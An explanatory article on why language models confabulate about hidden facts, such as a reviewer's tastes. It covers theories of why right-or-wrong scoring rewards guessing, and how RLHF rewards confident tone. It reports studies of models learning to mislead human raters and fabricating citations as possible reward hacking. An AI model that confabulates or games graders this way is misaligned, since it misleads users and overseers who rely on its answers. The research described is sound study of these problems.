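# Confabulation by Language Models About Hidden Facts, Including What Evaluators Prefer

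## What it means for a model to confabulate about a hidden fact

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People use them to look things up, but also ask about matters that no reference work covers, such as what a certain editor likes, how an audience will take a speech, or what an examiner really gives marks for. The models usually answer, sometimes with a fluent, specific statement about something they had no way to observe. Many researchers call such a statement a confabulation, a term borrowed from neurology.

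Suppose a writer gives a model a draft and the name of the person who will review it, and asks how the reviewer will react. The model answers that she "dislikes long introductions". She has never written about her tastes, none of her reviews is public, the writer supplied none, and the model ran no search. Yet the answer reads the same as it would from a colleague who had worked with her for ten years.

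The reviewer's taste is a hidden fact, meaning one that the model could not observe in its training text, in the conversation or through its tools. A model confabulates when it presents a fluent, specific claim as knowledge without an adequate basis, even if the claim turns out to be true. The last part of that definition is contentious, and the word's medical history helps to explain it.

### From the memory clinic to the chatbot

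The German neurologists Bonhoeffer, Pick and Wernicke brought the term "confabulation" into medicine in the early 1900s, according to Hirstein's *Introduction* to a collection on the subject. Their patients had what doctors later named Korsakoff's amnesia. When asked what they had done the day before, these patients described events that had never happened or had happened long ago. A man who had retired twenty years earlier might say that he was at the office doing the year-end inventory.

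Doctors later applied the word to patients whose memory was fine, including split-brain patients, whose brain halves have been surgically separated. If an experimenter puts a key in such a patient's left hand while his eyes are closed, only the right hemisphere gets the information, but only the left can speak. The patient confidently says he is holding a pen or a lighter. Hirstein thinks these cases require both damage to memory or perception, which leaves a gap, and further damage that disables the checking that would normally catch a bad answer. Patients with only the first kind of damage tend to say they can't remember.

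Traditionally, confabulation meant a false report about a memory. Hirstein argues that a confabulation need not be false. He gives the example of a Korsakoff's patient who gets the day of the week wrong four times in a row and then correctly says it is Tuesday, having arrived at the fifth answer in the same way as the other four. He therefore defines confabulation as a confident, sincere claim based on a thought that is ill-grounded, when the speaker should know it is ill-grounded but doesn't. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, uses the term "veridical confabulation" for confabulations that happen to be true. His example is a hypochondriac who, on almost no evidence, seems to remember having had thyroid cancer, and who did have it, although nobody detected it.

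Many reviewers lose patience with long introductions, so the model's sentence has a fair chance of being right about any one of them by luck. If the reviewer's report complains about the introduction, the writer will probably conclude that the model had an accurate picture of her, but one correct guess is very weak evidence of that.

Bernecker is not satisfied with "ill-grounded" either, because he thinks a person can have decent justification for a confabulated memory. On his account, confabulation lacks the right causal history. A genuine memory depends on the past experience, so a different experience would have left a different memory. He proposed this only for human memory, but it applies rather well to models. Suppose the reviewer had loved long introductions. The model received nothing about her, so its input would have been the same. Its answer would also have been the same, apart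 from random variation, so it carries no information about her.

Most definitions of confabulation in AI research depend on whether the claim is true, and they conflict. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve the word for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary", meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a model that, given the same question about a cancer drug's target, sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines confabulation in nearly the opposite way, as an error that persists whatever one changes when running the model. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* instead describes it as an answer given without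 sufficient knowledge to support it, though it also predicts that such answers will vary from run to run.

The choice of definition matters for the reviewer claim. If the claim happens to be true, neither error-based definition counts it as confabulation. It may well be stable too, since a model that has learned reviewers' most common complaint could produce that complaint every time.

### Lies, guesses, bad sources and inferences

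*The Polite Liar* (2025) draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who must know the truth in order to hide it, and a "bullshitter", who is indifferent to whether a statement is true. A chatbot could come close to lying about the reviewer if the company running it had included her real preferences in its instructions, with an order to keep them private, and the model then told the writer the opposite. In the original example, the model has no such information to conceal.

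A labelled guess can have almost the same content as a confabulation. For example, a model might say, "Many reviewers dislike long introductions, but I have no information about this one." This guess is based on a base rate, which is how often something happens overall, without information about the particular case. The guess and the confabulation may both lead to the advice to shorten the introduction, but the label affects how much weight the writer should give that advice when it conflicts with other evidence, such as a friend's recollection that this reviewer enjoys a slow start.

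Some errors come from a model's training text. For example, a model might repeat a blog post's false report that the reviewer hates long introductions. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) call such a model misinformed and do not count its error as confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues make the same distinction.

An inference from evidence also differs from confabulation. Suppose the writer pastes in four of the reviewer's past reviews, and three of them ask for a shorter opening. If the model then says "She dislikes long introductions," it is drawing a conclusion from those reviews. The conclusion may be wrong, but different reviews would have led to a different answer, whereas a confabulated answer doesn't depend on evidence in this way.

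All of these can produce the same sentence, and a user often cannot find out whether a person's name appeared in the training text. Even people who judge answers using a definition disagree. In *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar had three students label 608 answers from one small model. Agreement was 0.605 for a single rater, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some types of confabulation were hard to tell apart in borderline cases, and this difficulty is a general one, even though the study was small.

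Models confabulate about public facts too. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked a small model who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars, and it confidently named a man other than the winner, Rod Steiger. Anyone can look that up, and a larger model would quite likely get it right, but a larger model trained on the same text would still have no information about the reviewer.

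### The argument over the word

"Hallucination" is the more common and broader term, usually covering any plausible but false statement by a model. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without a stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. They argue that "confabulation" describes making up details without implying consciousness, although they admit that fewer people understand the word. De Boer and colleagues agree for text, but find "hallucination" more fitting for speech-recognition software that transcribes words nobody spoke. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, also prefers "confabulation" as the better-calibrated borrowing. The US standards agency NIST lists confabulation among twelve risks of generative AI in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*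 (2024), though it defines the term by falsity.

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, would drop both words, as well as "bullshit". They object to "confabulation" partly because clinicians and philosophers have never agreed on what it means, so it can't clarify anything else. They say that narrowing it to memory doesn't help, because a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. They add that people confabulate largely to make sense of their own lives, and that there is no evidence that chatbots do anything similar.

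Much of this objection seems right. Hirstein's conditions about what the speaker believes, and ought to know, have no agreed counterpart in a model. But the objection applies less to a definition that mentions only a claim, how the model presents it and what basis the model has for it, since none of these requires a view about machine minds. De Boer and colleagues similarly limit the comparison to observable gap-filling and say that the underlying mechanisms differ.

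### Why a fact is hidden, and what could reveal it

Facts escape a model for different reasons, and the reason largely settles what could later confirm or refute a claim.

| What is hidden | What a model might say | What could confirm or refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A person's private taste | "This reviewer dislikes long introductions." | Her reviews of several drafts, some with long openings and some with short ones |
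| An undisclosed procedure | "The journal weights originality above clarity." | The scoring sheet, if the journal releases it; failing that, the results of many submissions |
| An attribute the user never mentioned | "As a first-time author, you should expect this." | The user, immediately |
| A future reaction | "She will ask you to cut the first two pages." | Her report, once it arrives |
| The model's own workings | "I compared your draft with her earlier reviews." | Records of what the model received and which tools it ran; measurements of its internal state |

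Other people may know a fact that is hidden from the model. The writer knows whether this is a first book. Someone typing into a chat window can't see the model's workings, but researchers with access to the model can measure them. Kazei did this with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal numbers from just before it produces its first word. In two of three small models, the probes were better than the wording of the question at predicting whether the model would refuse or confabulate.

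In *Ayer's Verificationism*, an excerpt from his book *Language, Truth, and Logic*, the philosopher Ayer distinguished claims that nobody can verify in practice from claims that nobody could verify even in principle. His example of the first kind was the claim that there are mountains on the far side of the moon. No rocket could yet take anyone there to look, but he knew what looking would involve. A Soviet probe photographed the far side in 1959. Most claims about reviewers also can't be verified now but can be checked once a report arrives or an editor talks.

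Claims about a reviewer's taste need a looser standard of verification than claims about the far side of the moon, because no number of reviews strictly proves a dislike. Ayer's weak sense of "verifiable" fits here, since it requires only that experience can make a claim probable. Asking the reviewer is of limited help because people are often mistaken about their own reasons.

Some claims can never be checked because they are so loose that every outcome fits them. If a model tells a writer that a reviewer "responds to authenticity," the claim fits both a rave and a rejection. Ayer held that a statement compatible with any future experience has no factual content. Whether or not he was right, the writer can't learn anything from such a claim. Other claims can be checked at first but not later. If the model predicts how the reviewer will react to a draft, and the writer cuts the introduction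 on the model's advice, the reviewer never sees the long version. The writer may still learn something about her taste from her response to other drafts, but can no longer check the prediction about this one.

Existing research on hallucination is not much help with claims such as a remark about a reviewer's taste, which has no source text to contradict. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 evaluations in which people judged model output for hallucinations. Most judged the output against a source text, such as the article a model had summarised, and only seven papers used outside knowledge. Few made clear whether a statement had to contradict something to count as a hallucination or only had to be unverifiable.

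### How developers train a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. This procedure doesn't check whether the sentences are true. Most people who write things like "she hates long introductions" about a reviewer, editor or teacher have presumably met the person, but the model learns only from the text.

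A chatbot draws each token of its answer according to the probabilities the model gives. As Pantsar and Fabry note, it does not always choose the most likely token, so the same question can produce different answers.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers. They also ask people which of two answers they prefer, and use those judgements to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of the human judges. Further training pushes the assistant towards answers that score well. For some tasks an ordinary program scores the answers, for instance by checking a sum. A grader is the person or program that assigns the score, in training or in a test. A grader who reads an answer saying that the reviewer dislikes long introductions normally has no more access to her than the model had, and has to go by how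 the answer reads.

Post-training can also teach a model to abstain, meaning to decline to answer or say it doesn't know. Kazei points out that the developers of Llama 3, Meta's family of open models, included a stage for this, in which they found questions the model answered confidently but wrongly and trained it to refuse them. The published reports on two rival families, Qwen3 and Gemma, describe no similar stage. To identify wrong answers, developers need right answers to compare them with, and they have none for questions about the reviewer's taste.

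Instead of abstaining, a model can state how confident it is in its answer. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* gives the usual example of a weather forecast, where it should rain on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. A model can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the individual case. If 40% of reviewers complain about introductions, a model that says "40%" for every reviewer is perfectly calibrated, but its estimate doesn't help the writer distinguish this reviewer from any other.

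## Why next-word training and test scoring produce confident guesses

A model with no information about a reviewer will often state what that reviewer prefers, when it could answer "I don't know". The most developed theory of why is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a later version of which appeared in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). In this theory, pretraining leaves a model prone to certain false statements even when every sentence in its training text is true. Developers then test their models with scoring rules that give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that gives that answer.

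"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with an example about its first author, Adam Kalai. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

### Telling valid statements from errors

Kalai and colleagues start from the idea that producing a valid statement is in some sense harder than recognising one. They divide all the plausible statements on a subject into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. They imagine a quiz in which half the items come from the training text, all of it valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this quiz without extra training, because it assigns a probability to any piece of text. A statement is accepted as valid only if the model gives it a probability above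 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors.

Their Theorem 1 connects the quiz to the model's own writing:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model writes an error. The misclassification rate is the share of quiz items that the rule gets wrong, and it is about one half when nothing separates valid statements from errors. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. With many questions, the theorem uses the largest number of valid answers for any question and the smallest number of errors for any question. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements the rule accepts and the total probability that those statements have in the training text.

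The proof adds up the rule's two kinds of mistake on the quiz. The first is accepting an error. The model writes each accepted error with probability above 1/|E|. The second is rejecting a valid statement. If the rejected valid statements make up a large part of the training text, a model with a small δ must put about as much probability on statements below the cut-off. Each valid statement there gets at most 1/|E|, so together they take up at most |V|/|E| of that probability, and the rest goes to errors.

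A birthday example shows how strong the bound can be. Suppose the training text doesn't mention a woman's birthday, and the model has to give a date, so it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, of which one is right and 364 are wrong. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the rule rejects them all. It therefore classifies every error correctly but misclassifies every valid item, which makes the misclassification rate one half. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the model's real error rate is 364/365. Both round to 99.7%.

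The argument works only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues give a fairly convincing reason to expect this after pretraining. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that comes next. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling their probabilities down or up together would reduce the penalty, and training should make an adjustment that simple. Kalai and colleagues also reprint OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores.

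### Whether errors are inevitable

The theorem's bound on errors has no force when δ is large, so some programs can avoid hallucinating. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and neither does one that looks up a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator and otherwise abstains. Both imitate the training text very poorly, so their δ is large. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield went further than the theorem when he wrote, in *Why OpenAI’s solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT*, that the paper shows hallucinations to be "mathematically inevitable".

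Kalai and colleagues therefore call hallucination inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. It adds that abstaining can take less ability than answering. A small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to work out how far to trust its answer. The question about the reviewer looks like the easy case, since the model only has to recognize that it has no information about her.

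A model that declined every question would be useless, and nobody has shown that a broadly capable model can abstain exactly when it should. Whether one can is an engineering question that the theorem doesn't settle.

Some of the theorem's assumptions are harmless. For example, it assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods. Real text contains plenty, so real models should do worse than the bound. The theorem's treatment of errors is more questionable, because someone has to decide which false statements are plausible enough to count, and that decision changes |E|. This is easy for a birthday, where the possible errors are the other dates in the calendar, but for a person's taste the result depends heavily on which false statements are counted.

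### Facts that appear only once

The best-known result in the theory concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, so learning a thousand of them doesn't help a model predict the next. A model can get a famous birthday such as Einstein's right because its training text repeats it many times. Other birthdays might appear once, in an obituary, or never.

Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the number of questions whose answers appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. In their proof, an ideal model memorises every fact it has seen, even those it saw only once, so all its errors are on facts it never saw.

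Alan Turing worked out that the share of observations seen exactly once, the singletons, is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large training text appear only once, then about a fifth of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will belong to people whose birthdays the model has not seen. A calibrated base model states a date for these people about as often as the text does, and because it is guessing among 365 dates, it is nearly always wrong.

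The full theorem gives a lower bound on the error rate that holds with probability at least 99%. The bound is the singleton rate minus three terms: 2/|E|, δ, and a term for chance variation of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The chance term is large unless N is huge. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate for birthdays is only about 8% with a million examples and about 19% with a billion. The "at least 20%" version therefore applies only to very large training sets. The team also proves that the bound is close to the best possible, by describing a calibrated method whose error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate.

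One step in the proof, which is in the supplement to the Nature version, applies to many questions besides birthdays. If the training data don't contain the answer to a question, the finished model doesn't depend on what that answer is. One can therefore treat the answer as if it were drawn at random after training, so anything the model says about it is a guess. Similarly, the model would have described the reviewer discussed earlier in the same way even if she had loved long introductions.

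### From birthdays to a reviewer's taste

Kalai and colleagues write about birthdays, dissertation titles and letter counts. They do not discuss private tastes, and the following application to the reviewer is not theirs.

No text records whether she dislikes long introductions, and it can't be inferred from other reviewers' tastes. In this she is like the woman with the unknown birthday, but the number of wrong answers is different. If the question is whether she likes or dislikes long introductions, there is one valid answer and one error, so |V|/|E| is 1. The cut-off is also 1, and since no statement can have a probability above that, the rule rejects everything. The misclassification rate is again one half, and the bound comes to 1 − 1 − δ, which is zero or less, so every model satisfies it. If "I don't know" also counts as a valid answer, the bound is lower still.

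The team has a separate theorem for small numbers of options. It covers pure multiple choice, where exactly one answer is right and abstaining is not allowed:

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × misclassification rate

Here C is the number of choices. The preprint uses the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the same type could reach, and illustrates it with an old kind of language model that looked only at the previous two words. If such a model has to finish "She lost it and was completely out of…" or the same sentence beginning with "He", its input is "out of" in both cases, so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow and must be wrong at least half the time. The supplement proves a version that uses the model's own misclassification rate at a suitable cut-off. If reviewers are evenly split on long introductions and nothing in the model's input shows which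 side this reviewer is on, both rates are one half.

A model that invents tastes is right about half the time, and more often if it goes with the majority. If 70% of reviewers dislike long introductions, a model that says this of every reviewer is right 70% of the time. This makes invented tastes much harder to notice than invented birthdays. Someone who checks ten invented birthdays will almost certainly find ten mistakes, but would find only about five in ten invented tastes, and may well conclude that the model is a decent but imperfect judge of people. The first three tastes checked have a one in eight chance of all being correct.

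A more detailed guess is more likely to be wrong, somewhat like a guessed birthday. "She stops reading if the research question is not on the first page" can be wrong in many more ways than "she dislikes long introductions", and a user who can check it is more likely to catch the error. The open question "What does she dislike?" is less clear-cut because it has many true answers as well as many false ones.

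The singleton result also doesn't directly apply to the reviewer. It covers facts that would turn up if one kept collecting text of the same kind, and a taste that nobody ever writes down would not turn up. Extending the result to her assumes that a model treats questions about her like questions about people whom others have described. The proof doesn't establish this assumption, though it seems likely, because people who know nothing about a reviewer's taste rarely publish a sentence saying so, and the model therefore has few examples of ignorance to imitate.

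The theory also does not cover a writer who asks how "my reviewer" will react without naming anyone. Two writers can send the same words and need opposite answers, but Kalai and colleagues define errors by the question and the answer alone. They acknowledge this limitation with the example of a question about phones that the user meant to be about landlines, and suggest adding hidden context as future work.

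### Errors about things the model has learned

Missing information doesn't explain every false statement. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, even though the question contained all the information it needed. DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a poor model. Their theorem allows for these errors, but the singleton result doesn't apply to them.

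*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models for errors of this sort. Each question gave a description that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. With web search switched off and only a name allowed as the answer, error rates on 2,925 of these questions ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight model configurations. Many of the errors came from models that answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. A second set of 500 questions covered everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models say to walk, which leaves the car at home. Gemini got 3.6% of the 500 questions wrong, and DeepSeek got 36.4% wrong.

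Hu and colleagues explain this as a frequent association overriding a rarer but relevant one. Their mathematical argument assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two associations, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The test results are better evidence. If the explanation is right, a model guessing about the reviewer may produce a complaint about long introductions because such complaints are common, even when the writer has mentioned that she enjoys a slow start. However, Hu and colleagues did not test tastes.

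### Why guessing wins under right-or-wrong scoring

Pretraining can explain where false statements come from, but post-training is supposed to remove them. Kalai and colleagues think it fails to do so partly because of how the field scores models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is the better policy whenever p is above zero. A blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, and a blind guess at a two-way preference would earn half a point if tests included such questions.

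The team checked ten popular tests, including GPQA (hard science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs), and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and an honest "I don't know" may still score below a reasonable answer that contains an invented claim. Access to a search engine does not change the incentive, because if a search for the reviewer's opinions finds nothing, a guess still scores better on average than saying so.

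Penalties for wrong answers do change it. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong one lose L points and an abstention earn 0. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × L

points from answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Call that threshold t. With a penalty of 3 points, t is 3/4. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain, while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2 and should answer. With no penalty the threshold is zero, which is ordinary right-or-wrong scoring.

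Turned round, the formula gives the penalty needed for any chosen threshold, L = t/(1 − t). Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 need penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The preprint prints 2 for the middle one, which is a slip. Another edition of Xing's essay, Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, has the correct figure.)

The penalty for wrong answers doesn't distinguish knowledge from a guess that is likely to be right. If 70% of reviewers dislike long introductions, a model that says a particular reviewer dislikes them can expect 0.4 points when the penalty is 1, even if it has no information about her. When the penalty is 3, its expected score is negative, so it should abstain. A scorer who checks only whether answers are true will reward a confabulation whenever the base rate is above the threshold set by the penalty.

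### Printing the penalty in the question

Negative marking is an old idea that several national examinations have used. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the scoring rule, known as an open rubric. The instruction would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and give the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The same model can then do well at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. If the rule is secret, one developer may build a cautious model and another a bold one, and their ranking depends on a penalty that neither developer knew. Kalai and colleagues also want the rule in the main tests that developers compete on, because they expect a few specialised honesty tests to have little influence beside hundreds that reward guessing.

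The Nature version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reports an experiment that gave four leading models different instructions about abstaining. The experiment used all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and a language model graded the answers. An experiment like this can show whether a finished model responds to a stated penalty, but not why it guesses when no penalty is stated, because the experiment doesn't change the model's training.

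Penalties greatly change how models compare. OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its 2025 models. The newer, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. Applying the penalties to these percentages gives the following scores per 100 questions.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
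|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −56 | −201 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −212 | −651 |

On accuracy alone, the older model is slightly ahead. With any of the penalties, it is far behind, and both models score below zero, which is what a program that always abstains would get. Even the more cautious model was right on only 46% of the questions it attempted, too few for a threshold of 50%. The comparison is a little unfair to both models, since they weren't warned about penalties and might have abstained more if they had been.

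Xing's main objection is that the proposal would make chatbots worse to use. This worry is reasonable, given that gpt-5-thinking-mini already declined about half of these questions. But instead of flatly refusing, a model can also respond honestly by hedging, leaving out doubtful details or asking the user a question, as Kalai and colleagues mention. The writer would probably be happy with a clearly labelled guess.

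### Does scoring explain why the guessing persists?

Even if guessing is the best policy under a scoring rule, the rule may not be why models guess. OpenAI concedes that tests "do not directly cause hallucinations". A public test normally affects a model through developers, who choose training methods that raise the model's score. Training rewards affect the model more directly, and they may follow a different scoring rule from the test.

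Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether rewards explain why models fabricate citations. Naboulsi preregistered the predictions and put 900 questions about case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models at different stages of training. Some questions had well-known sources, some obscure ones, and some none. Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations also raised it sharply in post-trained models, but not in base models. The theorem about pretraining doesn't account for a rise of that size.

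But Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would be greatest where fabrication was most tempting, and it wasn't. Models that have learned to follow instructions might simply supply citations when asked, whether or not they have any. Naboulsi's verdict on the reward explanation is "possibly, but not proven". According to the study, proving it would require changing the reward during training.

Other researchers have changed the reward, though for answers to factual questions rather than citations. In one common method, the training software samples several answers to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average. *TruthRL* (2025) describes a group of two answers, one an abstention and the other an invention. If both score −1, training favours neither, but if the abstention scores 0, training favours it. In the experiments, the right-or-wrong reward quickly drove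 abstention to nearly zero, while a reward that scored abstentions separately from wrong answers preserved it. *KARL* (2026) similarly reports that the right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention, though it also made models more accurate, even on tasks outside the training set.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) went further and gave expressions of uncertainty the same full score as right answers. Before this training, the open model Qwen3-8B rarely abstained. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Part of that rise must come from skipping questions it would have got wrong. Out of every 100 questions, the trained model got about 18 right and 27 wrong, so it lost a few correct answers but avoided many false ones.

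These experiments are the best evidence for the second half of the theory, because the amount of guessing changed when researchers changed the reward for abstaining. They do not establish how much of the guessing in commercial chatbots has this cause, since companies combine many kinds of training.

If expressing uncertainty always earns full marks, the confidence threshold for answering is 100%, and a model that maximised its score would never risk an answer. According to *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Qwen3-8B still answered because that was the smallest change to its existing behaviour that earned the reward. *KARL* reports that when every response in a group is either wrong or an abstention, any extra credit for abstaining, however small, pushes the model towards abstaining more. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that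 a moderate reward for abstaining cut wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

All of these rewards depend on an answer key, and there is none for the reviewer's taste. A model that learned to abstain on questions with a key might still abstain on questions about her.

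## What human feedback rewards when the rater cannot check a claim

Where no answer key exists, developers rely largely on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is post-training that uses a reward model built from people's choices between answers. If a question is about a hidden fact, the people comparing the answers usually don't know that fact.

### One comparison, step by step

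Suppose a rater sees the writer's question about the reviewer and two answers. Answer A says that she dislikes long introductions and stops reading if the research question is not on the first page. Answer B says that the model has no information about her. The rater has never heard of her and couldn't find her preferences by searching. But the rater can still judge whether an answer is plausible, specific enough to act on, and knowledgeable in tone, and A does well on all three. A rater who asked how the model could know her preferences would probably choose B, but the task doesn't require raters to ask that.

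Say that raters choose A in 70% of such comparisons. Reward models commonly turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The scores of the two answers are r_A and r_B, and the preference probability depends only on the difference between them. A probability of 0.7 gives r_A − r_B = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An even split gives a difference of zero, and a 90% preference gives about 2.2.

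This calculation does not depend on whether either answer is true. Even if the reviewer had loved long introductions, the rater would have seen the same two answers, and the gap would still be 0.85. Over thousands of comparisons about different people and products, the reward model can learn only what the preferred answers have in common, such as concrete detail and a confident tone.

The last stage of training can turn a moderate preference into a nearly fixed habit. Developers usually combine the reward with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If β is the weight of that penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(0.85/β). If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, a β of 1 leads to odds of 7 to 3, which matches the raters. A β of 0.1 leads to odds of about 4,800 to 1, even though three raters in ten preferred the honest answer. Real training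 doesn't fully reach this ideal, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

If 70% of raters preferred B, the same arithmetic would make a model abstain almost every time, so the model's behavior depends heavily on which answer raters actually choose.

### Tone and the people who judge it

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers give 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides) an overall score from 1 to 5, while a second group marked ten kinds of error in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other error. Factual errors lowered it much less. A rater could easily take an admission of ignorance, such as "I have no information about her", for a refusal.

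In a second experiment, the researchers told models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and collected ratings of 1,500 texts. They also checked a sample themselves, using 300 examples for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive texts. They also found more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, although good answers may tend to sound more assured. The raters could have looked up many of these facts. When a fact is hidden, raters have even less to go on besides tone, so the effect is probably at least as strong, but the experiments didn't test this.

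Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training on such judgements in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. RLHF barely improved the model's accuracy, but it made wrong answers more persuasive. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. In a similar test with computer programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but people found the evidence it invented after training more convincing.

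In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report two serious problems with the study by Wen's team. The reward models never saw the passages, and the training software cut the passages so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. When they repeated one of the three set-ups with full passages, a newer model and written reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Wen's team replied, in the version of the critique titled *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that withholding the passage was meant to simulate raters who have no time to check a long text.

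The critique greatly weakens the study as evidence about ordinary training, where models and raters can usually see the relevant material. But the flaw also makes the study close to an accidental test of hidden facts, because neither the model nor its automatic judge could see the answer, and the model could learn little except how to argue. Even on this reading, the result is fragile, because when Chandna and colleagues put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as training went on. They did not repeat the tests with people, so it is unknown whether that model's arguments became more persuasive.

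### Reward models that exaggerate, and flattery

A reward model may also pick up preferences that people don't have. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025; ICLR 2026) rewrote answers to strengthen one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, they compared the choices of four reward models with the majority view of three people on 100 pairs of answers. The reward models disagreed with people 39.4% of the time on average, and more than half the time for jargon and vagueness.

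The training data may explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons in which only one of the two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. A reward model can turn this slight preference into a consistent one. Across all five features, the correlation was −0.12 with people's choices in the rewriting test and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

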